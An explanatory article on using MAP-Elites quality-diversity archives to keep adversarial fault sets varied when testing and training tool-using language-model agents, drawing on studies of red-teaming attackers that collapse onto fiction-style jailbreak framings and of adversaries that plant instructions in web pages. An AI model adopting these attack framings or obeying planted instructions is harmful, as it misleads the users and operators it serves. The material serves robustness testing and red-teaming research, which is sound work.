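# Quality-diversity archives for keeping adversarial fault sets varied

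## Faults, adversaries and the need for variety

Fault injection means deliberately breaking a system in a controlled way to see how it responds. Engineers have long done this to operating systems and cloud services. More recently, researchers have applied it to tool-using agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling external tools and reading the results. The faults may come from a hand-written list, a random draw, or an adversary, which is a program or model that proposes faults and earns a reward whenever the agent fails. Such an adversary tends to find one fault that works and repeat it, which is known as collapse. A quality-diversity archive is meant to prevent collapse by sorting faults by their features and keeping the strongest one of each kind.

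### A refund, three times over

A tool-using agent runs in a loop. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the common version, in which the model writes some reasoning, calls a tool, receives the tool's output, and repeats these steps until it produces a final answer. A rollout is one complete run, from the user's request to the end. A clean run is a rollout in which every tool works as it should.

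In an invented example, a customer-service agent for an online shop has three tools, which search orders, read a single order and issue a refund. A customer writes that a kettle and a toaster both arrived broken and asks for the money back. In the clean run, the agent searches by the customer's email address, finds order 4471, reads its total of $64.00, refunds that amount and tells the customer. Real test environments are larger but have the same structure. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training tool-calling agents, counts 1,000 orders and 15 tools in the retail part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that many of these studies use. Seven of those tools can change the database.

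If the tool that reads an order times out, the agent gets an error message instead of the order. This is an explicit fault, because the error appears in the text the agent receives. A good agent calls the tool again, gets $64.00 and finishes as before, while a poor one gives up or makes up a total.

In the third version, the same tool answers promptly and in its usual format, but gives the total as $89.60, which is 40% too high. The agent refunds that amount, and the log contains no error. A plausible result that is wrong, like this one, is called a silent fault.

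Whether the agent could have caught the wrong total depends on what else it can see. If the order also lists the kettle at $40.00 and the toaster at $24.00, adding the prices would expose the error. *SSCBench* (2026), a benchmark concerned with what fault-injection tests can prove, makes the general point that later tool calls may contradict an injected error in time to prevent harm, too late, or never. Two rollouts with the same fault and the same bad ending can therefore be quite different evidence about the agent.

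The wrong total is realistic. In tests reported in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), a file read returned only half of the file's rows, and an agent added those up and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation on τ-bench for every model examined.

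### How the wrapper works

The usual way to produce these runs is to put a wrapper, a thin layer of software, between the agent and its tools. The agent calls a tool as always, but the wrapper intercepts the call and controls what comes back, so nobody has to damage the shop's database.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) presents a fault injector for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard through which agents reach tools. The injector handles each call in four stages. It observes the tool's name and arguments, then decides whether and how to interfere, using a random draw with a fixed seed. It acts by either forwarding the call and altering the response or withholding the response, and then records what it did. Neither the agent nor the tool needs modification, and the injector makes the same decisions whenever the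 seed and call history are the same.

Their paper also uses the distinction in dependability engineering between a failure, which is a visible departure from what someone expected, and a fault, which is its cause. Because systems are built on other systems, a tool's failure is a fault from the agent's side. Here, "fault" means a deliberate change to what a tool or environment does, made to test or train the agent, and "failure" means what the agent may do as a result.

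A wrapper that injects faults can either block the real tool or let it run, and this choice affects which failures it can produce. In *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), an explicit fault such as a timeout stops the call from executing, so the database doesn't change. A silent fault lets the call execute and changes only what the agent reads. This makes the database state easy to track, but it leaves out timeouts that happen after the call has executed. For example, a real refund tool can time out after the payment has gone through, and an agent that reasonably retries then pays the customer twice.

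### Four ways for a tool to fail

*ChaosLLM*, a 2025 workshop paper by Iannillo, distinguishes four failure modes for a tool: it is unreachable and rejects the request at once, it is slow but correct, it hangs and never answers, or it returns an incorrect response. Finer taxonomies exist, but these four are enough to begin with.

In a small experiment, Iannillo gave an agent five easy tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill or converting euros to dollars, and tools such as a calculator and search. The incorrect response had two versions, an obviously garbled value and a slightly altered one, which made five faults in all. Three OpenAI models (GPT-4, a smaller GPT-4 variant and o3) ran each combination of task and fault three times, for 225 runs. Each fault had 45 runs across the models, which ended as follows.

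| Fault | Correct | Wrong answer, no warning | Ran out of time | Error message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable | 31 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Slow | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hanging | 15 | 2 | 28 | 0 |
| Incorrect, garbled | 37 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Incorrect, slightly off | 20 | 24 | 1 | 0 |

Slowness did no harm because the agent waited. Hanging was the most disruptive fault, and in every run that survived it, the agent had done the sum itself without ever calling the blocked tool. The slightly wrong value did the most silent damage, with 24 confident wrong answers in 45 runs according to the paper's table (its text gives 26).

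These models are now old and were tested on toy tasks, so the exact counts matter little, but the gap between explicit and silent faults persists. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on longer tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks with working tools, 49% when one tool gave an explicit error that a retry would clear, and under 6% when one tool gave a plausible but wrong output that a retry would also have cleared. Warning the model about possible failures in the prompt raised the last figure to about 28%.

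*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* found silent faults less damaging. The study took successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step factual questions, corrupted one important tool output in each, and let the run continue with uncorrupted tools. Of the runs judged, 87.5% still reached the right answer, mostly without mentioning the bad output. The setting probably explains much of the difference, since an agent answering a factual question can come across the same fact again and revise its answer before submitting it, but an agent that has already paid out $89.60 can't revise the payment.

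### Testing and training with a fault set

A single fault yields an anecdote. To test an agent, researchers run it against a whole set of faults and compare the results with clean runs. The simplest summary is a ratio. Rabanser and colleagues define fault robustness as

R = min(accuracy under faults / accuracy on clean runs, 1).

If the refund agent resolves 80% of requests on clean runs and 60% under faults, its robustness is 0.75.

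Clean runs need care because an agent does not behave identically twice. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, found that two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Measured against that baseline, only the complete disappearance of a tool had a clear effect on the end state; timeouts and corrupted values did not. If a third of the faulted runs ended differently from a clean run, a tester would therefore be wrong to blame the faults. One remedy, used in *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026), is to record every tool response in a clean run and then replay the run with exactly one response changed, so that the agent sees the same material up to the fault.

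A robustness score also depends on the fault set as much as on the agent. Rabanser and colleagues injected API, authentication and tool-calling faults at random with probability 0.2, and found that most of their 15 models scored close to the ceiling. Iannillo and colleagues used a harsher mix, in which most faults persist once they appear, and saw the average task score fall from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The models differed too, so the comparison is loose, but readers need to know which faults were in the set to interpret either result properly.

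The same wrapper can supply training. In reinforcement learning the agent attempts a task several times, a scoring rule gives each rollout a reward, and the training algorithm makes the better rollouts more likely. Wu and colleagues use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) with groups of eight rollouts. It scores each rollout against its own group:

advantage of rollout i = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

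Suppose the order-reading tool times out in all eight rollouts. Six retry and refund the right amount, for a reward of 1, and two give up, for a reward of 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. Training pushes the agent towards retrying. Once all eight rollouts retry successfully, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the agent learns nothing more from the fault. The same happens when all eight fail. Chen and colleagues report that 38% of their training tasks would have produced no variation in reward without partial credit for unfinished work.

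### Lists, dice and adversaries

So the choice of faults matters for both uses, and there are three broad ways to make it.

A fixed list is the most orderly source of faults. In the benchmark of Zhu and colleagues, each task has a profile that specifies which tool will fail and the exact response it will return, so every model faces the same fault. Mazumder and Lia supply 120 scenarios, ten for each of twelve fault types. Fixed lists allow fair comparisons, but they contain only the faults their creators thought of, and an agent trained on a list may learn to handle those faults but not others.

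Random injection covers a wider range of faults. Chen and colleagues let each ordinary tool call through untouched with probability 0.6 and otherwise draw one of nine faults, up to a limit per rollout. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, borrow domain randomization from robotics, which varies training conditions so widely that real conditions are likely to fall within the range. Iannillo and colleagues base their fault probabilities on real problems, using 57,240 issue and pull-request threads from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tools. But a fixed random draw doesn't adjust to the agent's performance, so faults the agent learned to handle long ago keep appearing as often as faults that defeat it every time.

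An adversary uses the results of earlier faults to choose the next one. After it proposes a fault, the wrapper injects it and the agent attempts the task. The adversary receives a high reward if the agent fails and a low one if it copes. In research on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in the data an agent reads, *PIPETTE* (2026) similarly separates static attacks, which someone writes in advance, from attacks that change from query to query through reinforcement learning or a search guided by a language model. An adversary that proposes faults can be a way to focus a limited number of rollouts where the agent is weak, and need not represent a real attacker.

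The adversary needs limits. If it may permanently disable all three of the shop's tools, it will win every time, and the agent's only correct response will be to hand the customer to a human. Counting that handoff as a failure would reward the adversary for making the task impossible. Kraishan's faults fire once and then let the tool work again, so every task remains recoverable.

### What a thousand timeouts are worth

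Suppose the adversary has produced a thousand faults that make the refund agent fail, and all of them are timeouts on the order-reading tool. Their error messages are worded differently, and some report a wait of 30 seconds while others report 31. They form a single fault family, a group of faults that work the same way regardless of wording or parameters.

As a test, a set of a thousand independent timeout trials measures the pass rate on timeouts to within about three percentage points, but leaves the pass rate on wrong order totals unknown. The set is even less useful for training. The agent can handle all thousand faults by calling the tool again, and once it has learned to do this, the remaining examples produce groups of identical rewards, which give no training signal. Retrying also doesn't work for every other kind of fault. When Mazumder and Lia added automatic retries to the weakest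 agent in their study, its success on timeouts rose from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10. Its success on stale data stayed at 3 or 4 in 10 with every fix they tried, and retrying doesn't help there because it returns the same out-of-date record.

Some repetition is useful. An agent that has seen only one timeout message may learn that exact string, and a few dozen variants guard against this. But the number of variants keeps rising long after the benefit stops, and this can happen without an adversary. The fault profile of Iannillo and colleagues combined six kinds of misbehaviour with three patterns of persistence, giving eighteen entries. Of the 1,905 faults that fired during the experiment, only nine came from the twelve entries for temporary or on-and-off faults, which the researchers say is too few to support any conclusion about such faults.

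In that case the lopsidedness came from the incident reports, and the researchers chose it knowingly. An adversary can produce a more lopsided set on its own, because its reward depends on how many failures it causes, regardless of which fault families they belong to. It gets the same reward for the thousandth timeout that makes the agent fail as for the first wrong total that does.

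## How an adversary collapses onto one fault family

If one fault family works slightly better than the rest, an adversary rewarded only for the number of failures shifts towards it, and that family's lead grows each round. The most detailed measurements of this come from red teaming, where one language model writes prompts meant to elicit harmful answers from another.

### The reward for a single attempt

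Suppose the adversary is also a language model, trained by the same group-relative method as the refund agent. It proposes a group of faults for one task, and each fault earns 1 if the agent fails and 0 if the agent copes. As before, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a red-teaming attacker this way, with groups of 16 attempts. If four of the 16 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

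The formula has no term for a fault's family. Suppose ten of the 16 faults are timeouts, three of which succeed, and six are wrong order totals, one of which succeeds. The advantages of the timeouts sum to about +1.2 and those of the wrong totals to about −1.2, so on balance the update makes timeouts more likely and wrong totals less likely, even though one wrong total defeated the agent.

The rarer a success is within its group, the larger its advantage. A single success among 16 attempts gets an advantage of +3.87, so when most attempts still fail, luck strongly affects which family pulls ahead. In Tava's three training runs, groups with a single success accounted for between 45% and 66% of all positive advantage over the first three updates, and less than 8% over the last three.

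### A small lead compounds

In a constructed example with two fault families, timeouts make the agent fail 60% of the time and wrong totals 50% of the time. The adversary starts with equal shares of each. After every round, it multiplies each family's share by that family's success rate and rescales the shares to total 100%, so the ratio of timeouts to wrong totals grows by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 per round.

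| Round | Timeouts | Wrong totals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 71% | 29% |
| 10 | 86% | 14% |
| 20 | 97% | 3% |

The collapse raises the adversary's overall success rate only from 55% to just under 60%, while one of its two fault families nearly disappears. By round 20, about two in three groups of 16 contain no wrong totals, so the adversary has few chances to learn that wrong totals still work half the time.

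Real training doesn't follow this rule exactly, but two theoretical papers reach similar conclusions about reinforcement learning in general. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a model that chooses among outcomes i, j and so on with probabilities p. For an idealised learner they derive

rate of change of log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

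where a is an outcome's reward minus the current average reward. Each outcome's probability multiplies its own advantage. Of two equally good families that both beat the average, the more common one therefore grows faster.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the optimum of training with the usual penalty, weighted by β, for drifting away from the original model. At that optimum, the ratio of two outputs' probabilities is their ratio under the original model multiplied by exp(difference in reward / β). For rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 and a common β of 0.001, this factor exceeds 10⁴³.

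The papers disagree about what happens to equally rewarded outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues find that the penalty keeps them in their original ratio, whereas Sinha and colleagues, who leave the penalty out of their derivation, predict that the more common one comes to dominate. On either account, a family that starts out rare cannot catch up with an equally effective common one.

### Measuring the collapse

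*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker trained with group-relative rewards settled almost entirely on one framing, presenting the harmful request as material for fiction. Tava set out to reproduce the effect and track it over time.

The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, and the defender (the model under attack) was the smaller Phi-4-mini. A classifier judged whether each attack had succeeded, and its verdict was the attacker's only reward. In each round, the attacker twice wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, with a training update after each batch. The defender then had one update to teach it to refuse attacks that had worked. Three runs with different random seeds each lasted 12 rounds, or 24 attacker updates.

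Tava's measure is attack diversity retention (ADR). It relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. At each checkpoint the attacker writes eight attacks for each of 26 requests outside the training set. For request b, d_b is the average cosine distance between all pairs of its attacks, and

ADR after update u = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0),

where the sums run over the requests and update 0 is the untrained attacker. A value of 1 means that the attacks are as spread out as before training. Tava counts a value reliably below 0.75, a loss of more than a quarter of the spread, as a reduction, provided the attacker has also become more effective.

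In the checks after 24 updates, retention was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. The attacker's first attempt succeeded on at most 4% of requests before training and on 58% to 85% afterwards. But retention had first risen, reaching 1.41 in one run and 1.66 in another within the first two updates, so an early check would have suggested that training made the attacks more varied.

Tava also sorted the successful attacks into seven families by automatic labelling. Hypothetical framing, which casts the request as fiction or a thought experiment, grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. Format transformation, which asks for the content as a translation, list or similar, shrank from 53% to 16%. The runs differed a good deal. Hypothetical framing made up 79% of successes at the end of one run but 32% at the end of another, where three other families made up 17% to 30% each.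 Yet both runs had lost almost the same amount of embedding spread. An attacker can evidently narrow by repeating itself inside several families as well as by dropping families, and retention alone doesn't distinguish the two.

The size of the drop is also less certain than it seems from three nearly identical figures. Attacks grew longer during training, and longer texts tend to lie closer together in embedding space. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, retention was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Tava also decided to end training after seeing all three runs fall below the threshold, which can make the result look more certain than it is.

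### Where the narrowing starts

The defender may cause the collapse: as it learns to refuse more attacks, the attacker might narrow its range simply because fewer kinds of attack still work. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested this by training the attacker in three arms. The defender kept learning in the co-trained arm and never changed in the frozen arm. In the half-step arm, the defender kept learning while the attacker trained at half the learning rate.

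| Arm | ADR at iteration 12 | ADR at iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 |
| Co-trained | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Half step | 0.995 | 0.705 |

The attacker narrowed soonest against the frozen defender, so the narrowing doesn't require an adapting defender. Defender updates delayed it by about six iterations, but by iteration 24 the frozen and co-trained arms were close together. Smaller attacker steps delayed it further, partly because the attacker was learning more slowly. At checkpoints where 40% to 50% of the half-step attacker's attempts succeeded, its retention averaged 0.75.

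The records suggest instead that the collapse arises between the judge's verdict and the attacker's next batch. For each of the 72 attacker updates in the three earlier runs, Tava compared the successful attacks with all valid attacks on the same requests. The successful ones were closer together in all 72 comparisons, starting with the first update, though the comparisons aren't independent because they come from three gradually changing attackers. Over iterations 2 to 12, an attack whose nearest neighbour in the previous iteration had succeeded was also 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks. This advantage appeared in all three arms and was about as large just after a defender update as between updates.

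The two-family example assumes this kind of small, persistent edge. Tava didn't show directly that the reward amplifies it, because that would require measuring how likely particular attacks were before and after each update. In the earlier runs, families that did unusually well in one iteration did not reliably grow in the next, with correlations of only 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01.

Each arm also had one random seed, one classifier judged every attack, and one embedding model measured every distance. The edge could come from the classifier's biases as much as from the defender's weaknesses. The frozen and co-trained arms had identical set-ups through the second iteration, but their retention already differed by 0.16 by then, so chance matters too. The overall decline is therefore much better supported than the exact order of the arms.

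### From attack prompts to tool faults

All of this evidence concerns attack prompts, but we can reasonably infer that an adversary proposing tool faults would collapse in the same way, since the reward and the formula would be the same.

The differences between fault families may be even larger. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed about half of its tasks under explicit faults and more than 94% under silent ones. At those failure rates, the reweighting rule from the two-family example would raise the share of silent faults from half to 97% in six rounds.

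Some differences could have the opposite effect. An adversary that picks from a short menu of tools and error types may behave differently from one that writes free text. If the agent trains at the same time and learns to check order totals, that also pushes the adversary to try other faults, although it may just move from one repeated fault to the next. Tava's defender updates delayed narrowing but did not prevent it. However, each update was light, at about 12 optimisation steps, and a tool-using agent might adapt much faster.

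### Rewards for randomness and novelty

Several remedies change the adversary's reward but not its basic set-up. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld et al., 2024) combines two of them, an entropy bonus that rewards the attacker for being less predictable and novelty rewards for attacks unlike earlier ones.

Entropy measures how spread out the adversary's choices are, regardless of what those choices are. An adversary that always injects a timeout, with the waiting time drawn uniformly at random from 1,000 values, has an entropy of ln 1000, or about 6.9. An adversary that chooses evenly among ten fault families, with one fixed fault in each, has an entropy of only ln 10, or about 2.3. An entropy bonus would therefore favour the adversary that only injects timeouts.

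Bullwinkel and colleagues had a similar problem with their entropy bonus. It raised the attacker's final entropy per token (roughly per word) from 1.02 to 1.60, but the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request rose only from 0.30 to 0.34, and the success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. The attacker used a wider range of settings but still placed every request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario. A somewhat larger bonus made its output incoherent. They also tried a method that steadies entropy without a bonus, which preserved the success rate but did not change the dominant framing.

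Novelty rewards compare each attempt with earlier ones, usually by self-BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a text shares with the others, and by cosine similarity between embeddings. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) penalises both kinds of similarity to a pool of past successful attacks. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared attempts with only the last ten batches when it reimplemented the curiosity method as a baseline. With so short a history to compare against, the reward could let an adversary rotate through a few old tricks and be rewarded for novelty each time it returned to one.

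Attackers can satisfy a word-overlap measure more easily than an embedding measure. In Tava's second study, the attackers lost up to half of their embedding spread, while a measure based on shared three-word sequences stayed within 4% of its starting value. The attacks had converged in substance without repeating each other's wording, so a reward for new wording would have had little effect.

A different weakness of embedding distance is that it responds mostly to subject matter. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that shared a harmful request, an attack strategy or both. With one embedding model, prompts that shared both had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing only the strategy lowered this to 0.65, while changing only the request lowered it to 0.35. A fault adversary could probably exploit this by moving its timeout from the order tool to the refund tool,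 which might change the embedding more than replacing the timeout with a wrong total would.

Distance rewards can still help. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker penalized for similarity to a set of reference attacks. The penalty made the attacker slightly less successful on the kinds of request it had trained on, but somewhat more successful on other kinds, and its successful attacks were more varied. With other settings, the same penalty made training fail completely, and the researchers could not explain why.

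Sinha and colleagues address the compounding directly. They divide each reward by the frequency of its outcome within the group, so a rare success gets a larger reward than a common one. In their theory, the shares then settle in proportion to the rewards, which would leave the example's two families at about 55% and 45%. On a small grid world with several equally good targets, ordinary group-relative training concentrated on one target even with an entropy bonus, while the scaled version found them all. However, the method needs a rule for deciding when two attempts have the same outcome. If the rule compares exact text, every reworded timeout counts as a new, rare outcome, and the adversary gets the larger reward without leaving the family.

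### Strategy labels and content together

CoFiBreak combines a coarse reward for varied strategies with a fine reward for varied content. Its attacker writes multi-turn conversations. An attack qualifies for either diversity reward only if it passes an effectiveness threshold, so the attacker isn't rewarded for attacks that are original but ineffective.

For the coarse reward, a judge model labels the strategies in each turn from a fixed list, and an attack gets a higher reward for strategies that are rare in the rest of its group. When each attack uses only one strategy, the reward is −ln(share of that strategy in the group). An attack gets 0.29 if three quarters of the group use its strategy and 1.39 if a quarter do.

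An attacker could vary its strategies and still recycle the same persona, framing or output format, so Song and colleagues added the fine reward. To compute it, they first remove the part of each embedding that identifies the harmful request. They then reward an attack for its distance from the nearest attack in the group and from the most similar attacks in a store of earlier ones.

In a test on 30 requests, dropping the fine reward cut the diversity score from 0.26 to 0.18, and dropping the coarse one cut it to 0.24. Setting the effectiveness threshold to zero raised diversity to 0.32 but lowered the success rate of single attempts from 67% to 41%.

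The full CoFiBreak method gives the best evidence so far that changing an attacker's reward can make its attacks more varied without making them less successful. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, at least one of ten attempts succeeded for 98.8% of requests. CoFiBreak's diversity score was 2.1 times that of SEMA, a comparably effective attacker with no diversity reward. Song and colleagues also counted strategies against a separate list of 397 not used in training. For the same number of successful attacks on three frontier models, CoFiBreak used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct strategies as SEMA.

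An attacker can still collect the coarse reward without finding a new way to succeed. Suppose four turns of a five-turn attack use the strategy that three quarters of the group uses, and one turn uses the neglected strategy. Even after CoFiBreak's deduction for mixing strategies, this attack earns about 0.36, against 0.29 for using the common strategy throughout. CoFiBreak is deliberately designed this way so that the attacker can branch out without giving up what already works. A fault adversary could do the same by adding a harmless two-second delay to its usual wrong total, which would earn it credit for a second family.

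Another limit, which Song and colleagues acknowledge, is that the list of strategies can't take in new ones as they emerge. A fault from an unlisted family would get either no label or the label of the family it most resembled, so the coarse reward would give the adversary no particular reason to look for such faults.

### Species of similar prompts

Variety can also come from the way a search manages its population. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) describes an evolutionary search that keeps a population of prompts and creates new ones by rewriting and combining them. The search groups similar prompts into species and picks parents species by species, so that one successful line can't supply all the parents. It stops breeding from any species that has gone seven generations without improving.

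Shelar and Desell compared two similarity measures, one based on embeddings and one on a model that predicts whether two prompts imply each other. They paired each measure with two grouping methods, one that gathers prompts around a leader and one that links them through chains of neighbours. They ran each of the four combinations ten times, with 2,000 prompts per run. In every combination, the 50 highest-scoring prompts became less varied as the search went on.

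The number of species was a poor guide to variety. With embeddings, leader-based grouping typically ended with 89 species and chain-based grouping with 55, but the extra species did not reliably make the top prompts more varied. The implication model with chain-based grouping put a median of 99.5% of all grouped prompts into a single species, yet tied for the highest median score. Seventy of its best prompts belonged to no species. These covered only seven topics, and 34 of them came from one starting prompt. Embeddings with chain-based grouping did much better, with 20 topics covered by the 21 species that had a member in the top score band. However, topics describe what a prompt asks for, so prompts on 20 topics could all use the same technique.

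Species formed by comparing text would be an unreliable guide to fault families. An adversary could create a new species by rewording a timeout message until it no longer resembled the old ones. Comparing text would also group faults that require different responses from the agent. For example, an outdated order record and a momentary corruption can return the same wrong total, but a retry clears only the corruption. MAP-Elites, the best-known algorithm for building quality-diversity archives, sorts items by features that its user chooses in advance, which can include whether a retry would clear the fault.

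## How a MAP-Elites archive works

A quality-diversity algorithm looks for a large collection of items that are good in different ways, whereas most search methods look for a single best item. MAP-Elites does this with a grid. The user divides each chosen feature into ranges or categories, and the algorithm searches for the best item in each resulting cell. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) gave the first detailed description. In one of its examples, the features are a robot's height and weight and the score is its speed, so the finished grid holds the fastest robot for each combination of height and weight ranges, such as tall and light or short and heavy.

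In an archive of faults, a fault's features make up its descriptor, which determines its cell. The fault's score is its fitness, and the best fault found so far in a cell is that cell's elite.

### The loop

The user first needs a format for describing faults, such as a list of the tool, the false response and the calls affected. For now, a fault's fitness is the share of rollouts in which the agent fails. The algorithm, adapted to faults, runs as follows.

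```
archive = empty grid
repeat until the rollout budget runs out:
    if seeds remain:
        fault = next seed
    else:
        parent = elite of a randomly chosen occupied cell
        fault  = mutated copy of parent
    score = fitness(fault)        # run the agent under the fault
    cell  = descriptor(fault)     # find where the fault belongs
    if cell is empty or score > score of the cell's elite:
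        put fault and score in cell
return archive
```

Mouret and Clune use random seeds, but a hand-written fault list would also work. A mutation is a small change, such as a longer timeout or a different tool. A language model can make the change and aim it at a particular cell. *DéjàQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) keeps an archive of maths problems for training a model. It picks a strong problem and a category whose cell is weak, then prompts the model to rewrite the problem to fit that category.

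### Six cells for the refund agent

A small constructed archive for the refund agent has two axes: whether the fault is explicit or silent, and whether it affects one call, several calls before clearing, or every call. This gives six cells. All the faults below affect the tool that reads an order, and each gets 20 rollouts. The search tool also lists order totals, so the agent can find the right amount even if the order-reading tool never recovers. The failure counts are invented.

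| Step | Parent | Fault | Cell | Failures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seed | Timeout on the first call | Explicit, once | 2 | Fills the cell |
| 2 | Seed | Total 40% too high on every call | Silent, permanent | 17 | Fills the cell |
| 3 | Step 1 | Timeout on the first three calls | Explicit, repeated | 7 | Fills the cell |
| 4 | Step 3 | Same timeouts, reworded message | Explicit, repeated | 6 | Rejected |
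| 5 | Step 2 | Total 40% too high on the first call | Silent, once | 14 | Fills the cell |
| 6 | Step 1 | "Permission denied" on the first call | Explicit, once | 5 | Replaces step 1 |
| 7 | Step 2 | Total 5% too high on every call | Silent, permanent | 19 | Replaces step 2 |

After seven steps, four cells are occupied. The archive has kept a permission error that defeated the agent 5 times in 20 and discarded a wrong total that defeated it 17 times in 20, because each fault competed only with the elite in its own cell.

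### Why one family can't displace the rest

In MAP-Elites, a slightly stronger fault doesn't gradually take over the archive. It can't replace a fault in another cell, and it doesn't produce more offspring, because each parent is drawn from the occupied cells with equal probability. With four occupied cells, the subtle wrong total and the much weaker permission error each have a one-in-four chance of being the next parent.

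Mouret and Clune contrast MAP-Elites with an earlier algorithm that rewarded performance across the whole population and, separately, distance from other items. Suppose that algorithm finds the best item yet in a crowded, mediocre region. The item is neither among the best overall nor far from its neighbours, so it earns neither reward, whereas MAP-Elites keeps it because it outperforms the current elite in its cell.

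Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on simulated soft robots. In earlier work, an evolutionary search had rarely used a stiff, bone-like material, even after its designers tried many settings. Mouret and Clune's 128 × 128 grid had the proportion of bone on one axis and the robot's size on the other. MAP-Elites filled far more of the grid than a search for speed alone or a search that also rewarded difference from other robots. Its fastest robots were about as fast as those from the other two searches.

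However, MAP-Elites did worse than both on the average quality of the cells each method filled, probably because it spread the same number of tests over many more cells. The paper is a preliminary draft, and these comparisons use only five to eight runs per method.

The grid keeps the stored faults varied, but it doesn't control which faults the mutation step proposes. If a language model tends to write timeouts, most new faults will land in the cells for explicit faults and score lower than the elites already there. Much of the rollout budget is then spent on faults that the archive discards.

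### Collapse that the grid doesn't record

Every fault in the example affects the order-reading tool. No axis records which tool a fault affects, so the archive could fill all six cells without testing any faults in the search or refund tool.

Collapse can also happen inside a cell. In step 6, a permission error replaced a timeout. The agent should retry after a timeout, but retrying rarely fixes a permission error. The cell now contains one family, and the archive has lost its only one-off timeout.

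Items that are spread across the grid can also be very similar underneath. In another experiment, Mouret and Clune traced four randomly chosen elites and found that all four descended from the same random starting network. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argue that elites from different cells are likely to sit close together in the search space because high-performing items have much in common. This is useful for robots because it makes new elites easier to find, but in a fault archive it could mean that six elites share one trick, such as relying on the agent never to compare the order with the search results.

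Adding the tool as an axis would fix the first problem, but it would increase the number of cells from six to 18. The user also has to know which features matter, and Mouret and Clune acknowledge that MAP-Elites cannot add new kinds of cell as it runs.

The algorithm may also be unnecessary for a grid this small. Anyone can tell a fault's cell from its written description, so a tester could fill the two empty cells by hand. Mouret and Clune say that if a user can move directly through the feature space, an exhaustive search of it would do instead. MAP-Elites still helps to find the strongest fault in each cell, such as a total that is 5% too high rather than 40%. It is more useful when an axis depends on how the agent behaves, because then nobody knows a fault's cell before running it.

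### What makes a fault strong

The raw failure rate is a poor measure of fitness because it includes failures that would have happened without the fault. If a customer's request is so confusing that the agent fails half the time even when its tools work, a harmless two-second delay will score 50%.

Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSim2Real*, avoid most of this by comparing each attacked run with a clean one. They train a web agent against an adversary that plants instructions in web pages. The pages come from a world model, which predicts the page that follows each action, and a separate language model judges whether the agent completed its task. Training the adversary involves these steps:

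1. The agent attempts each task several times without interference. The system drops tasks that the agent completes less than half the time, then collects and saves a fresh set of clean runs on the rest.
2. The adversary proposes an instruction and the step at which to insert it.
3. The system replays each saved run up to that step, inserts the instruction and lets the agent continue.
4. The adversary earns credit for each run that the judge accepted before and now rejects, provided the instruction appeared on the page.

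Hashmi and colleagues call such a reversal a success flip. Apart from a penalty for repetitive wording, the reward is

reward = clean successes that fail when replayed with the attack / all clean successes.

Across 9,449 pairs of clean and attacked runs in their evaluation, 29.1% succeeded clean and failed under attack, while 16.6% failed both times. More than a third of the failures under attack had a clean counterpart that also failed, and a reward for raw failures would have credited the adversary with these failures too.

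Some flips still happen by chance. In 5.5% of the pairs, the agent failed the clean run but succeeded under attack, so outcomes evidently vary for reasons unrelated to the attack. A tester could correct for this by also replaying the saved runs without a fault. If a wrong total turns 14 of 16 clean successes into failures, but 2 of the 16 also fail when replayed without it, the fault accounts for failures in about 12 of the 16 runs, or 75%.

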